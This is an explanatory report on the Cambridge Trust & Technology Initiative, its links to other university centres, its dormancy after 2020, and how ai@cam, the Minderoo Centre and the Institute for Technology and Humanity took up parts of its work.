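The Initiative's steering committee linked it to several other Cambridge groups, often through the people who ran them. Robert Doubleday was executive director of the Centre for Science and Policy, which connects researchers with government. Richard Clayton directed the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, and Daniel Ralph was academic director of the Centre for Risk Studies at Cambridge Judge Business School. David Erdos was deputy director of the law faculty's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law. Tanya Filer led work on digital government at the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, whose co-director, Diane Coyle, later advised the Minderoo Centre.

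These connections were formally more senior than those the Initiative had with CFI or CSER, but a director's seat on a committee is weak evidence of joint work. The one clear case is the business school, which convened the 2020 webinars with the Initiative, supported by three Cambridge business networks. Lorenz (2020), the Initiative's coordinator, described the format of the unrecorded sessions as two fifteen-minute talks, followed by questions and conversation in small groups.

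Naughton and Sally West of the charity Age UK opened the series. According to the University of Cambridge's *Digital Democracy*, they discussed the power inequalities and the barriers for excluded people that came with the rush online during the pandemic. For the fifth webinar, in August, the Trust & Technology Initiative paired Moore, who spoke about secure computers, with Jennifer Daffron of the Centre for Risk Studies, who spoke about cyber risk.

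Daffron also wrote for the 2020 booklet. She wrote that WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that cost the NHS £92 million, had not reduced people's trust in digital systems, whereas COVID-19 had made them depend on those systems more and trust them less. Her evidence for greater dependence is good. For example, the number of daily Zoom users rose by almost 3,000% in just over three months. Her evidence for lower trust is much weaker. It is mainly reports of scams, false rumours and insecure home offices, which are reasons to distrust technology but don't show whether people did.

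### The Minderoo Centre in 2026

Neff still leads the centre and is also professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Gina Neff*. The Minderoo Foundation's first grant to the centre was for five years, according to Naughton. The foundation's latest gift, which the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL) announced in July 2026, renews its support for three years.

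The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy has also moved. *Technology and democracy*, from the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), now describes CISL as the centre's home. CISL works mainly with business leaders and policymakers. The centre's research focuses on rights and accountability, fair and sustainable changes to work and the economy, and the protection of democracy. Its recent activities include an event on women's safety online and a project by Julia Rone on how labour migration contributes to digital autonomy.

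CISL says the partnership's purpose is to help businesses through the AI transition, which is quite different from the original plan to train journalists and inform the public. That work could conflict with the centre's criticism of technology companies. But most businesses buy AI from those companies rather than build it, so they have their own reasons to want their suppliers held to account.

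## What changed with ai@cam and the Institute for Technology and Humanity?

The Initiative faded out and may never have formally closed. There was no announcement, date or sum of money, unlike with the Minderoo Centre's move to CISL, which had all three.

### What became of the Initiative

The Initiative's term as an SRI ended in 2020, and the newest item on its news page is dated 21 December that year. In September 2024 the University of Cambridge listed four SRIs (museum and library collections, precision health, quantum and advanced materials, and reproduction) and three networks (digital humanities, immunology and metabolism), but not the Initiative. By July 2026 reproduction was no longer on the list, and the Initiative was still absent. Neither the Initiative nor the University appears to have announced a closure, a renewal or a merger.

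The organisers had hoped to continue. In the 2020 booklet, the Trust & Technology Initiative wrote of starting conversations "beyond the 2020 horizon" and invited researchers to host events and help run its activities. The most likely explanation for the silence that followed is that the award paid for the coordinator, and that a network of volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere did little without one.

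The Trust & Technology Initiative's name outlasted its activity. In November 2025 its contact page still listed Simon Moore and Jat Singh as co-chairs. Singh has since become a professor at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. His profile there, RC Trust's *Prof. Jat Singh*, describes the work of his Cambridge research group mostly in the past tense but his role as co-chair in the present. Academics often copy old biographies between websites, so this is weak evidence that the Initiative is still active. But a group can keep its name and chairs after its SRI award ends, so "dormant" is a safer description than "closed".

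### Why Cambridge set up ai@cam

In April 2022, sixteen months after that last news item, the University published *AI@Cam*, a review of its work on AI. Neil Lawrence, the professor of machine learning who co-chaired the Data Trusts Initiative, led the review with Jessica Montgomery, who now directs ai@cam. It drew on a survey of researchers in late 2021 and on workshops that ran into spring 2022.

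It found AI research in all six Schools, on subjects from medicine to museum curation, but little connecting the work. Outsiders respected this research but often needed personal contacts to find it, so companies without them missed out.

Academic careers made the problem worse. Universities reward depth in a single field, but a project that applies machine learning to ecology, for example, has to satisfy reviewers in both fields, and neither group may see it as part of their field. Short contracts and slow administration discouraged people further. The review also warned about hype. It cited a study which found that, of hundreds of AI tools built to detect COVID-19 in chest scans or predict how patients would fare, none was fit for clinical use.

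The review proposed a "flagship mission" with five functions:

- building collaborations between disciplines on social and scientific problems;
- involving the public, and organisations that use AI, in the design of research;
- giving new projects a place to start quickly;
- teaching AI skills across the University and beyond it;
- connecting Cambridge's expertise to national policy.

Departments already did all of these things in their own ways, and the review stated that ai@cam would fill gaps and build on what worked rather than centralise them. It cited as the precedent Cambridge Zero, which the University had launched in 2019 to coordinate research on climate change.

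The review does not name the Trust & Technology Initiative, but the omission means little because it does not name CFI or CSER either, and both were active at the time. In the foreword, Anne Ferguson-Smith, then the University's pro-vice-chancellor for research, called for a "gateway" for people outside Cambridge, a word the Initiative also used for itself. The word is common in university strategies, so it doesn't show that one body inspired the other, though her call does show that the need remained. The Initiative had offered outsiders a way in for two years, and the review found that they still relied on people they knew. The Initiative probably could not have changed this with a coordinator and a small budget.

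### What ai@cam has funded

ai@cam began by paying for research. The first five projects, described in ai@cam's *University of Cambridge announces research challenges to showcase its new approach* (2024), covered fertility, climate change, language, mental health and the use of AI by local councils. According to ai@cam's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), it supported 29 projects in its third year: seven two-year "challenges", eight six-month "sprints", eight on the University's own administration and six with local government.

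The six local government projects belong to the Local Government AI Accelerator, which has £180,000 from central government and gives each project £25,000. Council staff first presented their problems to researchers at a fair in November 2025. One team is training a system to spot dumped waste using cameras already on refuse lorries. Another is using nearly a decade of anonymised records from the London Borough of Camden to predict the outcome of bids for social housing, so that residents and officials can see how the process works. A third is designing rules for AI systems that give early warning when vulnerable tenants need support.

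ai@cam also held public discussions with more than 100 Cambridgeshire residents, and used their views to set the criteria for judging proposals. This gave the public more influence than anything the Initiative organised. It partly answers Julian Huppert's worry that his DeepMind Health panel had no claim to represent the public. The residents did not choose the projects, however, and a hundred people from one county can't speak for tenants in Camden.

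In one of the administrative projects, staff wanted to use AI to check that students' choices of exam papers followed the rules, a job that took weeks of staff time every year. They found that an ordinary computer script could do it in seconds, and that AI was useful mainly for checking and improving the code.

The largest financial figure in the annual report, over £150 million, is the value of funding bids that ai@cam supported, and most of that money may never arrive. Its AI-deas projects had won a little over £300,000 in follow-on funding. The report also says researchers consistently credit ai@cam with making their progress possible, but it doesn't compare them with similar teams that went without its help. ai@cam considers long-term funding its main problem. The accelerator depends on funding from year to year, and ai@cam wants endowed professorships and postdoctoral posts that outlast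 a single project.

The programmes at ai@cam have continued since. A second round of sprints runs from November 2026 to May 2027, with up to £25,000 for each team, according to ai@cam's *Cambridge researchers invited to apply for second AI-deas Sprint Programme* (2026). One of the projects in its late October announcement, *Six Cambridge projects to explore how AI is changing teaching and learning* (2026), looks at supervisions, Cambridge's small-group teaching.

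### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

The University launched the Institute on 21 November 2023 with the philosopher Stephen Cave as director. It brought together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), but not the Minderoo Centre. The University's launch article, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, mentions neither the Minderoo Centre nor the Initiative.

CHIA's researchers build AI, whereas CFI and CSER mainly study its consequences. Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director, argued at the launch that AI should adapt to people's needs rather than the reverse. For example, one CHIA doctoral student was improving "eye typing", which lets people with severe motor disabilities communicate by moving their gaze. Korhonen also wanted to extend language technology to at least a thousand more languages, because systems such as ChatGPT worked mainly in major ones.

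The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes itself as an "umbrella structure" for centres that continue their own work. The centres share premises in Mill Lane and an administration that handles budgets, recruitment, space and grant applications. The University of Cambridge's job advertisement *Institute Manager* (2026) gives annual spending as about £6 million, more than a hundred times the yearly SRI award in the 2020 call. The manager runs the administration and reports to the School of Arts and Humanities, to which the Institute belongs.

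Each centre has kept its name and still has its own leaders. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*, Sonja Amadae now directs CSER, a post the historian Matthew Connelly held at the launch. Rachel Adams is CFI's executive director and Ramit Debnath is CHIA's. Cave is CFI's academic director. He now leads the Institute jointly with Korhonen, who still directs CHIA (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Academic staff*).

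Teaching has grown quickly, and by September 2026 the University offered seven postgraduate courses through the Institute. CFI has a PhD in AI and society and two master's degrees, one of them the part-time course for professionals that the Initiative publicised in 2020. CSER offers a master's and a PhD in global risk and resilience, and CHIA offers both in human-inspired AI. The centres run these courses separately but have begun to share some teaching. Students on the three PhDs can organise joint seminars, and CFI's PhD students can sit in on modules from the Institute's master's courses if their supervisors agree.

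At the launch, the University described the Institute as "closely tied" to ai@cam. ai@cam's latest annual report shows little sign of this. It doesn't mention the Institute or its centres, and it lists no Institute affiliation for any of the project leads or steering group members it names. Individual researchers may well work together, but the two institutions seem to operate largely separately.

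ai@cam's link with the Minderoo Centre is easier to see. Gina Neff, the centre's executive director, sat on the steering group until autumn 2025. The centre also worked with ai@cam and the Bennett School of Public Policy on a policy brief about "sovereign AI", roughly a country's ability to control the AI it depends on. The brief argued that Britain had strong research but poorly connected policies on innovation, industry, competition and government purchasing, which left its AI infrastructure dependent on others. Laura James had wanted the Initiative to study this kind of corporate and political power.

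### Three ways to coordinate researchers

| | The Initiative | ai@cam | The Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Volunteers employed in departments | A core team, with funded projects in all parts of the University | Staff and students of three centres |
| Money | SRI award and a Mozilla grant | University, government and other funding, much of it short-term | About £6 million a year in spending |
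| Subject | Trust and power in digital technology of all kinds | AI, especially its practical use | AI, other technologies and catastrophic risk |
| Authority | Could invite people to take part | Can fund projects and assemble joint bids | Can employ staff, manage budgets and run degrees |

The most important difference is in authority. The Initiative's coordinator could ask a busy engineer to give a talk but had little to offer in return, whereas ai@cam can provide seed money and technical help. When UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, opened a large call for proposals, ai@cam put together a bid from five departments in four weeks. It has no power over those departments, though the pro-vice-chancellor for research sits on its steering group. The Institute has the most control, but only over its own centres.

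Money also influences which questions people ask. James opened the Initiative by arguing that people should sometimes distrust a technology or refuse to use it. In its annual report, ai@cam measures its success by new companies, working tools and AI systems in use, so it has less reason to find that a council should not use AI. The exam-paper project suggests that ai@cam can report unwelcome findings. But nobody lost much from the decision to use a script instead of AI, and it would be harder to give the same advice to a government department that was paying for the work.

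### What continued and what did not

ai@cam now does most of the Initiative's work as a meeting place and a gateway, at least for people interested in AI. It holds larger events than the Initiative did and, unlike the Initiative, can fund the projects that come out of them. Its Policy Lab briefs officials, and the Institute's degrees give students far more than the weekly reading group could.

Research on trust continues inside the Institute. Adrian Weller, formerly on the Initiative's steering committee, is still a programme director at CFI (Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*). Umang Bhatt, CHIA's assistant professor in trustworthy AI, studies when people can rely on AI in settings such as hospitals and schools. Bhatt says on his website that he plans to open a Trustworthy AI Laboratory and that CFI's trust and transparency programme provided some of his earlier funding.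 That programme was CFI's own work before the Institute existed, so little of the credit for it belongs to the Initiative.

Many of the Initiative's topics have no obvious new home. It published essays on mental health in Singapore's "smart" districts, on how email undermines trust within teams and on what would happen if Uber failed. An editor at ai@cam or CSER would have little reason to commission any of them. Moore's work on secure processors has no obvious new home either, since they protect any program, whether or not it uses AI.

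Secure hardware is the clearest gap. Cambridge engineers still design processors and lawyers there still study who is liable when computers fail, but neither ai@cam nor the Institute has taken on bringing them together. CHIA combines technical research with the humanities, but its subject is AI. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because there is little evidence that presenting Moore's work alongside other disciplines in the Initiative's booklets and webinars led to joint research on hardware.

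### Was either body a successor?

The best argument for continuity is the overlap in people. Singh, the Initiative's co-chair, had profiles at both the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and ai@cam (each titled *Jat Singh*), though they don't describe his work for either body. Weller was at CFI throughout. Lawrence, who co-led the review behind ai@cam, had co-chaired a project in the Initiative's research directory. But the University has a limited number of specialists in AI and society, so most of these people would probably have taken part in any Cambridge body concerned with the subject.

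The University seems to have published no record of ai@cam or the Institute succeeding the Initiative, though a formal succession would normally leave a document. It did record that its first SRIs became Interdisciplinary Research Centres, and it named the three centres that formed the Institute. The dates don't suggest a handover either. The review behind ai@cam appeared more than a year after the Initiative's last news item, and the Institute opened nearly three years after that item. It is reasonable to say that ai@cam took up the Initiative's gateway role for AI, but calling either body its successor would imply an institutional decision that nobody is known to have made.
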